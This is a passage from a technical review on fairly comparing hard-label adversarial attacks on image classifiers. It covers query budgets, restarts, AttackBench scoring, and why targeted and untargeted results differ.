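for some constant C ≥ 1. For CIFAR-10, with ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and C = 1, this is about 1.5 × 10¹³ draws. The figure is so much larger than 47 million mainly because the exponent no longer contains the factor ½ from the bound above. The theorem also needs a gradient that is spread over many values. If a single value carried the whole gradient, every sign direction would have an alignment of plus or minus 0.018, and no number of draws would reach 0.1.

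Liu and colleagues do not think an attack needs such close alignment. They cite earlier findings that the correct signs for the most important 20–30% of values are enough for success rates above 70%. But random sampling makes slow progress at any level of alignment. The following table uses the normal approximation and the flat boundary to show the median result for the best of N random directions:

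| N | Alignment, CIFAR-10 | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Alignment, ImageNet | Distance, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.044 | 23D | 0.006 | 158D |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 17D | 0.008 | 121D |
| 1,000,000 | 0.087 | 11D | 0.012 | 80D |

Sign-OPT reaches an alignment of about 0.20 on CIFAR-10 by adding and subtracting 200 random directions, whereas keeping only the best of 200 gives about 0.05. Each direction contains a little information about u, and keeping only one discards nearly all of that information.

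### Candidates with structure

The limit depends on d because the attacker chooses all d signs independently. An attacker who draws from a smaller set of patterns can do much better if the model is vulnerable to those patterns.

Suppose the attacker divides a CIFAR-10 image into 48 equal blocks and draws one sign for each block. Let s be the length of the part of u that such block patterns can represent, where u has length 1. A typical draw then has an alignment of s/√48. With s = 0.3 this is 0.043, more than twice the 0.018 for independent signs. Blocks help whenever s is above √(48/3,072) = 0.125, which is its typical value when u has no spatial pattern. So the advantage comes from knowing something about u in advance, here that neighbouring values tend to need changes in the same direction.

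Liu and colleagues measured how much a good pattern can help by comparing the distance to the boundary of the ResNet-50 classifier along several kinds of starting direction. The mean ℓ2 distance was 49.4 along Gaussian noise and 28.9 along a direction drawn from the original image's frequency statistics. They also prove that such directions have a positive average alignment with the signs of the gradient, while the alignment of purely random directions averages zero. The proof assumes that the frequency statistics are a good enough guide to the model's gradient, which an attacker who sees only labels can't verify beforehand.

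Simple sampling can beat a gradient-based search when there are very few dimensions to search. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers by rotating images by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about 10% of their size. Each candidate was defined by three numbers, the angle and the two shifts. They tried a grid of 775 combinations, a random sample of k combinations ("worst-of-k"), and 200 gradient steps on the three numbers.

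The grid search lowered accuracy from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. A few random draws were usually enough to succeed, while the gradient method was ineffective because it got stuck in the many local maxima of the model's error. These attacks don't fit into a table of ℓ2 distances because a small rotation moves nearly every pixel, so it counts as a large change under ℓ2 even when a person barely notices it.

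In 2019, sampling also did well in attacks that try to change as few pixels as possible. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, introduced CornerSearch, which has two stages:

- It tests every change of a single pixel to one of eight extreme colours and ranks these changes by their effect on the model's scores.
- It combines changes at random from the top 100, favouring those near the top. It tries pairs first, then groups of three, and so on up to a limit.

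CornerSearch's second stage never uses the result of one combination to choose the next. It orders its candidates by distance without querying the model, since the attacker already knows how many pixels each one changes. On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch changed a median of two pixels, compared with three for the Pointwise Attack, which had ten restarts, and between 11 and 47 for three white-box attacks.

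The sampling was simple, but it depended on a first stage that tested eight colours for each of 1,024 pixels, which takes 8,192 queries per image. The ranking requires confidence scores, so a hard-label attacker could not use CornerSearch in this form.

### When the candidates resemble one another

GuidedRay, the targeted attack of Yuan and colleagues, combines sampling with iterative search. The attacker starts with at least one picture of the target class, for example a dog when the original shows a cat. The attack then works as follows:

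1. Alter the dog picture at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours.
2. Subtract the cat picture and keep only the signs of the differences, which gives a direction of +1s and −1s.
3. Submit one image along this direction, at the same ℓ2 distance from the cat as the altered dog picture. If the model labels it "dog", accept the direction. Otherwise, discard it and return to step 1.
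4. Find the boundary along the accepted direction by binary search, then flip blocks of signs as in RayS until the image is close enough or the budget runs out.

The sampling stage keeps the first successful direction rather than the best, so it spends no queries on comparing successful directions. It relies on useful structure in the target picture. Yuan and colleagues tested this by checking 200 points along each of 5,000 directions per dataset. On ImageNet, 10.1% of directions from pictures of the target class reached that class, against 0.5% of directions from pictures of other classes. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 38.7% and 21.5%.

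The paper also reports that the single-query test in step 3 accepted 47.2% of directions from target pictures on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with these results. A direction that succeeds at one distance should normally also succeed somewhere along the scanned line, so this share should not be far above 10.1%. A possible cause is that the scan clipped all values to between 0 and 1, a step missing from the formula for the test.

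Yuan and colleagues also examined whether it helps to make the candidates more varied. In 100 trials on CIFAR-10, with 200 candidates per trial, they grouped candidates by how many signs differed from those of the first direction:

| Candidates | Directions that work | Sets with at least one that works |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 38% | 73% |
| Moderately varied | 39% | 92% |
| Varied | 40% | 98% |

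Of the sets of 200 similar candidates, 27% contained no working direction, and in the other sets about half of the directions worked. If the candidates were independent and each had a 38% chance of working, all 200 would practically never fail. Near-identical candidates tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 of them found a working direction about as often as three independent draws would have. The varied candidates found one about as often as eight independent draws would have.

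Some trials may also have used harder images, which would have the same effect as similar candidates. But Yuan and colleagues drew all three groups from the same pools, so harder images alone do not explain the rise from 73% to 98%. Part of the rise may come from extra information in the pools, which also included directions based on other pictures of the target class.

Variety was less effective on the datasets with more classes. Only 50% of the varied sets on CIFAR-100 and 55% of those on ImageNet contained a direction that worked.

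In a longer test of its sampling stage, with one target picture and up to 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a working direction for 42.0% of ImageNet images. The average over all images was 6,264 queries, with failures counted as 10,000, so successful runs took about 1,100 queries on average. If every candidate had had the same chance of working on every image, a 42% success rate would imply an average of about 4,500 queries for successful runs. The much lower figure suggests that some images were fairly easy and that many others had almost no chance with that one picture. With ten target pictures instead of one, the success rate rose to 75.1%.

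## Putting iterative and best-of-N attacks on the same budget

Suppose an experimenter runs two hard-label attacks on the same images, with the same goal and threshold. The first, called the sampler, is the best-of-N attack from the earlier example of unequal images. Each draw succeeds with probability 0.04 on half of the images and never on the rest, so the sampler succeeds on 32% of images with 25 queries, 49% with 100 and 50% with 1,000. The second is an iterative attack that succeeds on 10% of images with 100 queries and 70% with 1,000. All these figures are invented.

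There are several ways to give the two attacks "the same budget", and they produce different winners:

| Rule | Sampler | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries each | 49% | 10% |
| 1,000 queries each | 50% | 70% |
| 25 iterations each, where an iteration is one draw for the sampler and 40 queries for the iterative attack | 32% | 70% |
| The time of 100 consecutive queries, with the sampler submitting ten images at once | 50% | 10% |
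| 100 queries per run, with ten runs for the iterative attack | 49% | 10–65% |

### Equal total queries

Counting every query to the attacked model makes sense when queries cost the attacker money or risk detection. But this rule doesn't determine how large the budget should be. A small budget favours best-of-N sampling because its first query is already a complete attempt, whereas an iterative attack first has to find a starting point and a direction.

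*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found that the better method depended on the query budget in a related task, where the attacker uses a model's labels to work out whether an image was in its training data. One method adds random noise to the image and checks how often the label stays the same. Another searches for the model's decision boundary and measures the image's distance from it. On CIFAR-10, the noise method did best with fewer than 300 queries, and the boundary search overtook it at large budgets. At the paper's price of about 10 cents per 1,000 queries, 300 queries cost about three cents, so price alone would not keep an attacker to that budget.

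Engstrom and colleagues made an early comparison between sampling and iterative search on rotated and shifted images. Their random search used ten draws per image ("worst-of-10"). The following table adds the number of model evaluations per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Evaluations | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
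|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 1 | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| 200 gradient steps | about 400 | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Grid search | 775 | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Worst-of-10 beat the gradient attack with about a fortieth of the evaluations, so no rule for matching their budgets would reverse their order. The gradient attack, which starts from a random transformation, did about as well as a single random transformation with no gradient steps.

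Grid search was stronger than worst-of-10, but it used 77 times as many evaluations. A fairer test would compare the grid with 775 random draws. More evaluations would probably not have helped the grid much. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) used a grid of 7,500 transformations in some experiments, and accuracy fell only slightly further.

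### Equal iterations

An iteration is one pass through an attack's main loop, so comparing attacks at equal iterations favours the one that does more in each pass. In the invented example, the sampler makes 25 queries in 25 iterations, while the iterative attack makes 1,000.

Suya and colleagues argue that giving each attack the same number of iterations is not a fair rule, even when all the attacks are iterative. Their main evidence concerns transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example entirely on surrogate models before trying it on the target. Such attacks hardly query the target, so papers usually equalize steps on the surrogates rather than queries, often at 10 steps for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues object that this cuts off attacks that are still improving. A real attacker would continue as long as it helped, or until time or computing power ran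 out.

They tested this with targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, using four surrogates and the classifier DenseNet201 as the target. They first ran every attack for 100 iterations instead of the usual 40, which improved most of them. They then gave every attack 30 minutes per batch of five images. Two of the attacks, SMI-FGSM and MIDI-FGSM, are iterative versions of the fast gradient sign method. SMI-FGSM did slightly better at equal iterations, but MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast and did better at equal time. With enough iterations, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, in less time than Admix-FGSM took for 40 iterations.

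But more iterations do not always help. Against a classifier trained to resist attacks, another method's success rate peaked after about ten iterations, even though the attack kept improving on the surrogates. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot detect that peak.

### Equal running time

Suya and colleagues recommend comparing transfer attacks at equal execution cost, such as running time on the attacker's computer. For attacks that query the target, they want it reported alongside the number of queries. They show how the two measures can favor different attacks by comparing two hard-label attacks, BayesOpt and RayS, on the classifier Inception-v3. BayesOpt, from *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), chooses each query by fitting a statistical model to all earlier answers, which becomes very slow as the answers accumulate. It had a higher success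 rate than RayS at small query budgets, but RayS was well ahead at equal running time.

The main objection to this rule is that running time also depends on the hardware and the code. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue in *COCO* that processor time depends on the programming language, the coding style and the machine, which are hard to control. Their platform for comparing optimization methods instead counts evaluations of the function being minimized, which correspond to queries here.

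Timings in *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of white-box attacks, support this objection. PGD repeats small gradient steps, and APGD does the same but adjusts its step size automatically. In the ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10, with images in batches of 128, PGD took 282 seconds for 1,990 forward and backward passes, while APGD took 712 seconds for only 1,530. The extended version of *AttackBench* (2024) also gives results for one image at a time, and there each attack took 10.0 seconds. The gap in the batched test must therefore come mostly from the batching or the software.

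Suya and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of measure have limitations. They ran one experiment at a time on a single machine, so their timings are consistent with one another, but MIDI-FGSM might not be twice as fast on another machine.

The two sides are partly concerned with different resources. A query count reflects almost none of the work in a transfer attack, because nearly all of it takes place on the surrogates. For a hard-label attack, queries are often the scarcer resource. Hansen and colleagues point out that readers can usually convert evaluation counts into time afterwards if a method's own calculations turn out to be slow. This is easy when a paper gives both the number of queries and the calculation time per query.

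Submitting queries in parallel changes the comparison again. A sampler can send all its draws at once, while an iterative attack has to wait for answers before choosing its next query. In the invented example, sending ten draws at a time lets the sampler make 1,000 draws in the time of 100 consecutive queries. Its success rate only rises from 49% to 50%, because it cannot succeed on the remaining images.

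Many iterative attacks can also send some of their queries in parallel. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) notes that the vast majority of its queries are for estimating directions, and that these queries are independent of one another. The waiting time for such an attack depends more on the number of rounds than on the number of queries.

### Restarts

Restarting an iterative attack and keeping the best run turns it into a best-of-N attack in which each candidate is a whole run. Ten runs of 100 queries use 1,000 queries. If a paper reports this as "100 queries" and allows the sampler 100 queries, the iterative attack gets ten times the sampler's budget.

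The benefit of restarts depends on the images. Ten independent runs succeed on 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of images if every image has a 10% chance of success in each run, but on only 10% if the same images succeed each time. A fair comparison uses results for 1,000 queries, so 65% against the sampler's 49% does not show that the iterative attack is better. One long run of the iterative attack succeeds on 70% of images, so restarts are a poor use of the budget in this example.

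In a second 2016 paper also titled *COCO*, Hansen and colleagues explain that restarts tend to increase the number of problems a method solves but do not generally change the assessment of the method, because the extra successes take more evaluations. This holds only if the experimenter counts the evaluations from every run.

The number of restarts can put an attack at a disadvantage even when a paper counts them correctly. *SDM* (2026) compares a new white-box attack with PGD, APGD and another baseline at totals of 10 to 1,000 iterations. APGD had five restarts for totals up to 100 and ten for larger ones. At a total of 10 iterations, each APGD run therefore had only two steps. Raising the total from 100 to 200 doubled the number of runs but left each at 20 steps.

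The paper concludes that APGD performs poorly when computation is very limited and levels off only after 500 iterations. The results don't show how much of this is due to the restarts, since a single run of APGD would have had five times as many steps at the smallest totals. SDM was ahead at every total, but the restarts may explain part of its lead at the smallest ones.

Restarts also explain much of the difference between two versions of APGD in AttackBench, where the original code scored 90.9% and another library's version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the drop to the number of random starts, which was one in the original code and five in the other library. The extra starts used up queries that the attack needed to search for smaller changes. Experimenters can avoid such problems by choosing the number of restarts separately for each attack and budget, using images outside the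 test set.

### Passing the sampler's best candidate to the iterative attack

The attacker can also combine both methods by sampling first and then refining the best candidate. *CGBA* (2023) does this for targeted attacks by drawing lines from the original image towards several pictures of the target class and starting from the line with the nearest boundary point. Using just a few pictures gave significantly better results than using one chosen at random.

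The sampling stage can be hard to see in a description of the whole attack. For example, *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) uses Sign-OPT to find the initial change, and Sign-OPT has its own best-of-N stage.

In the invented example, the attacker might use 25 queries for sampling and 975 for refinement. The sampler succeeds on 32% of images, and the iterative attack then works on the rest. Suppose it does as well with 975 queries as it would with 1,000. The combined success rate then depends on which images each method can handle:

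- 70%, if the iterative attack could have handled all the sampler's successes anyway;
- about 80%, if success with one method is unrelated to success with the other; and
- 100%, if the iterative attack can handle every image on which the sampler failed.

This rule favours the combination and cannot show which of the two methods is better alone. It can still be a good test of a new iterative attack if every iterative attack in the comparison gets the same sampling stage. If only the new attack gets it, the improvement may come entirely from the better starting point.

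### Fixing the budget or fixing the target

All the rules above fix a budget and compare what the attacks achieve with it, which Hansen and colleagues call the fixed-budget approach. The alternative, the fixed-target approach, sets a required quality and compares how many evaluations each attack needs to reach it. On a graph of quality against evaluations, the curves are compared along a vertical line for a fixed budget and along a horizontal line for a fixed target.

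Hansen and colleagues prefer fixed targets because the results are easier to interpret. An attack that needs half as many queries as another to reach the same distance is twice as fast, but if two attacks reach distances of 1 and 2 with the same number of queries, it isn't clear how much harder the smaller distance was to reach.

When attacks are compared at a fixed success rate, the experimenter still has to choose that rate, and the choice can decide which attack wins. In the invented example, the sampler passes a success rate of 10% after six queries, while the iterative attack may need up to 100. If the target is 60%, the iterative attack reaches it within 1,000 queries, while the sampler never reaches it.

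The BayesOpt paper includes a fixed-target comparison. It gave BayesOpt 1,000 queries and ran older attacks until they matched BayesOpt's best success rate or reached a limit of 50,000 queries on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10. No older attack matched that rate on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT needed about five times as many queries as BayesOpt, the largest ratio that the limit allowed. Because the target was BayesOpt's own best result, the comparison doesn't show whether an older attack would have been faster at reaching a lower or higher success rate.

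Attacks that never reach the target have no query count to compare. Hansen and colleagues deal with such cases by dividing all the evaluations a method used, including those in failed runs, by the number of successes:

average runtime = total evaluations / number of successes.

This estimates how many queries are needed if the method is restarted until it succeeds. For a set of images, it gives the number of queries per success for an attacker who moves on to another image after each failure.

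If the sampler stops at its first success and otherwise gives up after 100 queries, it uses about 127 queries per success. With a limit of 1,000, it uses 1,025, because it wastes 1,000 queries on each impossible image. The iterative attack uses between 900 and 1,000 queries per success with a limit of 100. With a limit of 1,000, it uses between 515 and 1,300, depending on when its successes occur. An attacker who only needs to succeed on some image is therefore better off using the sampler and giving up early.

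These averages can be very misleading for an attacker who has to alter one particular image. Hansen and colleagues warn that the formula makes sense only if the problems are similar enough to count as repetitions of one another. Half of the images here are impossible for the sampler, however many times it restarts.

### What the full curves add

The experimenter can avoid choosing a single budget by plotting the success rate against the number of queries. Readers can then find the success rate at any budget, or the number of queries needed to reach any success rate. For the sampler, one set of stored draws is enough to estimate the result at every N. Hansen and colleagues use such curves to show the share of problems solved within each number of evaluations. They prefer them to graphs that show each method's evaluations relative to those of other methods, because a curve of actual counts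 does not depend on which other methods a paper includes.

In the invented example, the sampler's curve would rise steeply and then level off at 50%, so readers would see that further draws are useless. The iterative attack's curve crosses the sampler's somewhere between 100 and 1,000 queries, but its two figures don't show where. If the iterative curve rises in a straight line, the crossing is at about 700 queries. If most of the iterative attack's successes come early, the crossing could be just above 100, and the sampler would be the better choice only for very small budgets.

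One long run does not always give the correct curve for an iterative attack, because some attacks adjust their settings to the total budget. In the transfer attacks of Suya and colleagues, for example, the step size is usually ε divided by the planned number of iterations. An attack planned for 100 iterations takes smaller steps than one planned for 10, so its result after 10 iterations may understate what the attack could do with a budget of 10. Such attacks need a separate run for each main budget.

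### AttackBench and the best result in the pool

AttackBench fixes the computing budget and scores attacks across the whole range of distances. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, all with an untargeted goal. Each attack could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. They limited passes rather than iterations because some attacks use more passes per iteration than others, and some add restarts or search for their own best settings.

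A wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish without an error but makes no further progress. The benchmark also records the best adversarial example found, since some programs return only the last one.

Attacks that need a fixed threshold must split the 2,000 passes among ten attempts at different thresholds, so each attempt gets about 200 passes, or 100 gradient steps. The benchmark doubles the threshold after a failure and halves it after a success until it has both an upper and a lower limit, then narrows the gap with a binary search.

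To score the attacks, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for each image. Together these distances form the result of an imaginary best attack. Let ε₀ be the largest of them. For images that the model originally classifies correctly, the score of a real attack is then

score = (ε₀ − its average distance) / (ε₀ − average distance of the imaginary best attack),

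where any distance above ε₀ counts as ε₀. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds below ε₀ scores 0%. The overall score is the average over several models. No attack reached 100% overall, so every one of them missed a smaller change that another attack in the pool had found.

The score depends on which attacks are in the pool. Here are three invented attacks on three images:

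| | Attack X | Attack Y | Attack Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Image 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Image 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Score with only X and Y in the pool | 82% | 73% | – |
| Score with all three in the pool | 60% | 80% | 0% |

Adding Z reverses the order of X and Y, although neither attack has changed and Z scores 0%. Z finds a smaller change for image 3, which lowers ε₀ from 4.0 to 2.5. Y's change of 3.5 on image 2 now counts as only 2.5, so Y is penalized less for it.

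Such a large reversal is much less likely with 102 implementations and thousands of images, but the pool of attacks could easily affect a comparison of a new attack with three or four baselines. AttackBench recalculates every score when a new attack improves on the best known distances, so a published score is meaningful only together with the pool used to calculate it. Each attack's own distances do not depend on the pool, and anyone who has them can recalculate the scores for a different one.

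## Why targeted and untargeted results do not belong in one ranking

Even with the same query budget, norm and threshold, an attack that must produce a particular wrong label has a much harder task than one that may produce any wrong label.

### The nearest of many labels

Let D(t) be the smallest distance from the original picture at which the model gives the wrong label t. An image with a wrong label always has some particular wrong label, so

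smallest untargeted distance = the minimum of D(t) over all wrong labels t.

The same reasoning applies along a single direction θ. The first point on the line with any wrong label is also the first point with that particular label, so the untargeted g(θ) equals the smallest targeted g(θ).

An untargeted attack on ImageNet only has to reach the nearest of 999 wrong labels, and most of the others may be much farther away. Suppose that, for each picture, 50 of the 999 labels lie within ε. A perfect untargeted attack would succeed on every picture, while a perfect targeted attack with a randomly chosen label would succeed on about 5% of them.

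The formula concerns the nearest images that exist, but an untargeted attack can miss the nearest one, so a targeted attack may sometimes find a closer image.

### No fixed exchange rate

The table of mean ℓ2 distances from Xu and colleagues gives an idea of the gap in practice. These are some of the results on Inception-v4 after 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
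| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 32.95 | 2.8 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 27.53 | 3.1 |
| AHA | 8.52 | 16.49 | 1.9 |
| QEBA | 3.66 | 18.00 | 4.9 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 3.12 | 21.44 | 6.9 |

For images of this size, the paper counts a distance below about 16.4 as a success. HopSkipJump's mean distance is well below that limit for the untargeted goal but twice the limit for the targeted one.

Part of the gap comes from unfinished searches. HopSkipJump's targeted distance fell to 19.52 after 20,000 queries, so 32.95 overstates the distance to the target class. The gap also depends on the model. On Swin Transformer, HopSkipJump's distances after 10,000 queries were 10.64 untargeted and 21.73 targeted, a ratio of only 2.0.

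The ratio between targeted and untargeted distances varies too much between attacks for dividing by a constant to convert one into the other. The order of the attacks also changes. In the untargeted setting, QEBA, a version of HopSkipJump that searches a smaller space, is far ahead of AHA, which uses past queries to guide its search, but AHA is slightly ahead in the targeted setting. Prior-OPT with two surrogates drops from second place among 21 untargeted results to eleventh among 19 targeted ones.

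Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, describe a pattern that may explain Prior-OPT's fall. Adversarial images made on a surrogate often cause some error on another model, but they rarely produce the intended label. For MIM, a well-known attack of this kind, they give success rates of up to 87.9% for untargeted attacks and about 20% at best for targeted ones. A surrogate's gradient may therefore be much less useful for reaching a particular wrong label than for moving away from the correct one.

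### RayS with and without a target

The most extreme change is in the results of Yuan and colleagues, who tested GuidedRay and five baselines with both goals. These are the success rates on ImageNet within 5,000 queries:

| Attack | Untargeted, ε = 0.03 | Targeted, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 19.2% | 35.5% |
| Tangent | 18.3% | 33.3% |
| Bounce | 20.1% | 29.0% |
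| RayS | 93.4% | 0.0% |
| GuidedRay | 93.9% | 40.2% |

The two columns have different thresholds. HopSkipJump appears to do better at the harder, targeted task only because it is allowed to change each value by nearly seven times as much there. Someone who ranked all twelve numbers together would wrongly conclude that the targeted goal is easier.

The larger threshold cannot explain RayS's targeted failure, since any success within 0.03 would also count at 0.2. RayS's targeted success rate is therefore zero at both thresholds. The order of RayS and HopSkipJump may not strictly reverse at a single threshold, because every targeted attack might fail at 0.03 and every untargeted attack might succeed at 0.2, leaving the two tied. But RayS's large untargeted lead clearly does not carry over to targeted attacks.

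RayS fails because it never finds a starting direction. Its first direction, all plus signs, brightens the whole picture, and flipping the signs in a block darkens that part. Such crude changes may soon produce some wrong label but have little chance of producing one particular label out of 999. When Yuan and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries just to find a direction that reached the target class, RayS succeeded on 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images, 13.5% of CIFAR-100 images and no ImageNet images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so the drop between them probably comes mostly from the number of classes.

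The directions RayS tries are also very similar to each other. Among its first 1,000 candidates on ImageNet, the average cosine similarity between two directions was 0.961, so they differed in only about 2% of their signs. This similarity helps only when the attack already has a good direction to refine.

Yuan and colleagues also built RayS-T, a version of RayS that receives the same picture of the target class as GuidedRay. It starts from the signs of the differences between that picture and the original, then searches as RayS does. They tested RayS-T only on CIFAR-100, where RayS succeeded on 3.0% of images within 5,000 queries and GuidedRay on 30.4%. They describe RayS-T's gain over RayS as modest and show its results only as a curve, which lies well below GuidedRay's.

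The conversion gives RayS-T a weaker starting point than HopSkipJump, which can start at the target picture itself, where the model already predicts the target class. RayS-T keeps only the signs of the differences between the original and target pictures, and the resulting line may never reach the target class. On CIFAR-100, only 12% of these lines reached it in one of the paper's tests and 38% in another, so RayS-T probably had no working direction to refine in most runs.

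GuidedRay is a more thorough conversion of RayS to the targeted goal and keeps its block search. When Yuan and colleagues replaced that search with random flips, the success rate on CIFAR-100 fell from 30.4% to 23.2%, still far above the 3.0% for RayS. Most of the improvement over RayS therefore comes from the starting point, and RayS's result in the targeted table is very weak evidence of how good its search is.

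### A benchmark that ranks RayS highly for both goals

Zheng and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their tests on ImageNet with ResNet-50, RayS was the best random-search method for both untargeted and targeted attacks. Several differences in the settings bear on this:

| | Zheng and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted budget | 10,000 | 5,000 |
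| Targeted budget | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Untargeted ε (ℓ∞) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Targeted ε (ℓ∞) | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Target label | middle of the model's ranking | random |
| Model | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |

The competing attacks also differ. The benchmark's random-search group contains Boundary Attack, Evolutionary Attack, GeoDA, SFA and RayS. The benchmark puts HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT in another group and does not include Tangent or Bounce. RayS could therefore be the best random-search method and still perform worse than every other baseline that Yuan and colleagues used.

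This is only part of the explanation, because the benchmark also reports targeted attacks on defended ImageNet models, where RayS and SFA beat the methods that estimate gradients. RayS and SFA each succeeded on more than 70% of images against every defence, compared with around 40% for QEBA and two similar methods. Sign-OPT often failed on every image.

The larger budget is unlikely to be enough. Until RayS finds a direction that succeeds, it keeps returning to the all-plus direction and flipping one block of it. The blocks keep shrinking, so later candidates are closer to a direction that has already failed. At one query per block, a block on ImageNet contains only about 18 values by the 10,000th query. Another 90,000 queries would mostly test tiny variations of the same brightened image.

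A starting image is a more likely cause. In the benchmark's common procedure, every hard-label attack starts from a point that already satisfies its goal. If targeted RayS followed that procedure, it had the information that RayS lacked in the other experiment. The published settings list no special parameters for RayS, so they don't show how its targeted version turned such a point into a direction of plus and minus signs.

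The figure of more than 70% also deserves some caution. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) tested Square Attack on two ImageNet classifiers trained on adversarial examples to make them more resistant. Square Attack sees confidence scores and needed only to produce any wrong label, yet it succeeded on only 56–70% of images at almost the same ε. It would be surprising if RayS, which has less information, did better at the harder targeted task. Zheng and colleagues used different defended models and ten times the query budget, but extra queries seemed to help little in Tariolle and Yger's experiment, where the attack on most images either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed. Without a rerun that states the starting point and the success test, the benchmark is weak evidence that RayS is a strong targeted baseline.

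### Who picks the label

"Targeted" covers several tasks, because experimenters pick the label in different ways:

- **The next label.** Xu and colleagues add one to the number of the correct class. ImageNet often numbers similar classes consecutively, with more than a hundred dog breeds in a row, so the target for one breed is usually another breed.
- **A random label.** Yuan and colleagues draw the target at random, so a dog may have to become a teapot.
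- **A label from the model's own ranking.** Zheng and colleagues take the label in the middle of the ranking for the original picture. Their software also offers the most likely and the least likely wrong label.

Cai and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for their attack, BASES. It combines 20 surrogates and adjusts their weights using the target's confidence scores, so it needs very few queries. They attacked DenseNet-121 with 100 images and three kinds of target:

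| Target label | Average initial confidence | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely wrong label | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 |
| Label supplied with the dataset | 0.000009 | 100% | 1.64 |
| Least likely label | 0.00000002 | 97% | 2.20 |

The average for the least likely label apparently leaves out the failures, because the maximum in that row is 15 queries, while the attack could use up to 50. If each of the three failures took 50 queries, the average including them would be about 3.6, more than three times the figure for the most likely wrong label.

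With the easiest target, the attack needed about as many queries as an untargeted one, which took 1.2 on average in a larger test on the same model. We would expect this if the most likely wrong label is usually also the nearest. An attacker who sees only the top label can't see how the model ranks the wrong ones. An experimenter who can see that ranking may still use it to choose targets, as long as every attack gets the same targets and the paper doesn't present the choice as one the attacker could have made.

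### Who supplies the pictures

The number of target-class pictures an attacker starts with can matter more than the choice of attack. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose steadily as Yuan and colleagues gave it more pictures of the target class:

| Pictures | Within 500 queries | Within 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 27.5% | 57.9% |
| 5 | 29.5% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 31.3% | 71.4% |
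| 30 | 36.2% | 77.4% |

With one picture each, GuidedRay was 4.7 percentage points ahead of HopSkipJump at 5,000 queries. Giving GuidedRay 30 pictures instead of one added 37.2 points. A comparison between GuidedRay with 30 pictures and HopSkipJump with one would therefore mostly measure the effect of the extra pictures. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by using a single picture in their main comparison, but they did not test how much the other attacks would gain from more pictures.

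The effect was smaller on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, ten pictures raised the success rate at 5,000 queries from 81.0% to 91.1%, and on CIFAR-100, 50 pictures raised it from 30.4% to 49.1%. Each CIFAR-10 image has only nine possible wrong labels, and one picture was enough to find a working direction for most images.

The experiment supplies pictures that the model is known to label correctly. A real attacker would have to check them, using one query per picture. Checking thirty pictures would take up little of a 5,000-query budget but 30% of a 100-query budget.

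Xu and colleagues use the same starting picture for every attack with a given target class. This is fair to the methods, but it makes the results for all test images with that target depend on one picture. If the teapot picture were an unusually poor starting point, every attack targeting that class would look worse.

### Can a targeted attack be a baseline for an untargeted one?

Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a targeted success rate is a lower limit on the untargeted success rate of the same runs. Targeted methods are therefore relevant to a paper about untargeted attacks, even though they solve a different problem. If a targeted attack has a higher success rate than a new untargeted attack under otherwise equal conditions, the new attack is less effective even at the easier goal.

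Cai and colleagues report such a case. On DenseNet-121 with the same ℓ∞ threshold, targeted BASES succeeded on 99.4% of images with an average of 1.8 queries. Untargeted P-RGF, an older attack that also uses surrogate gradients, succeeded on 92.9% with an average of 164 queries. BASES had far more help from its 20 surrogates, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the search method. But the difference in goals can't explain P-RGF's worse results, because P-RGF had the easier task. The same reasoning doesn't apply when an untargeted attack outperforms a targeted one, since a high untargeted success rate is weak evidence that an attack can produce any particular label.

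Aiming at a specific wrong label can be a better way to reach an untargeted goal. Tariolle and Yger showed this with attacks that use the model's confidence scores. One of these attacks, SimBA, makes small changes to the input and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the correct label. The confidence it removes may spread over hundreds of wrong labels. For example, if the correct label fell from 0.6 to 0.3 but no other label rose above 0.2, the attack would still fail.

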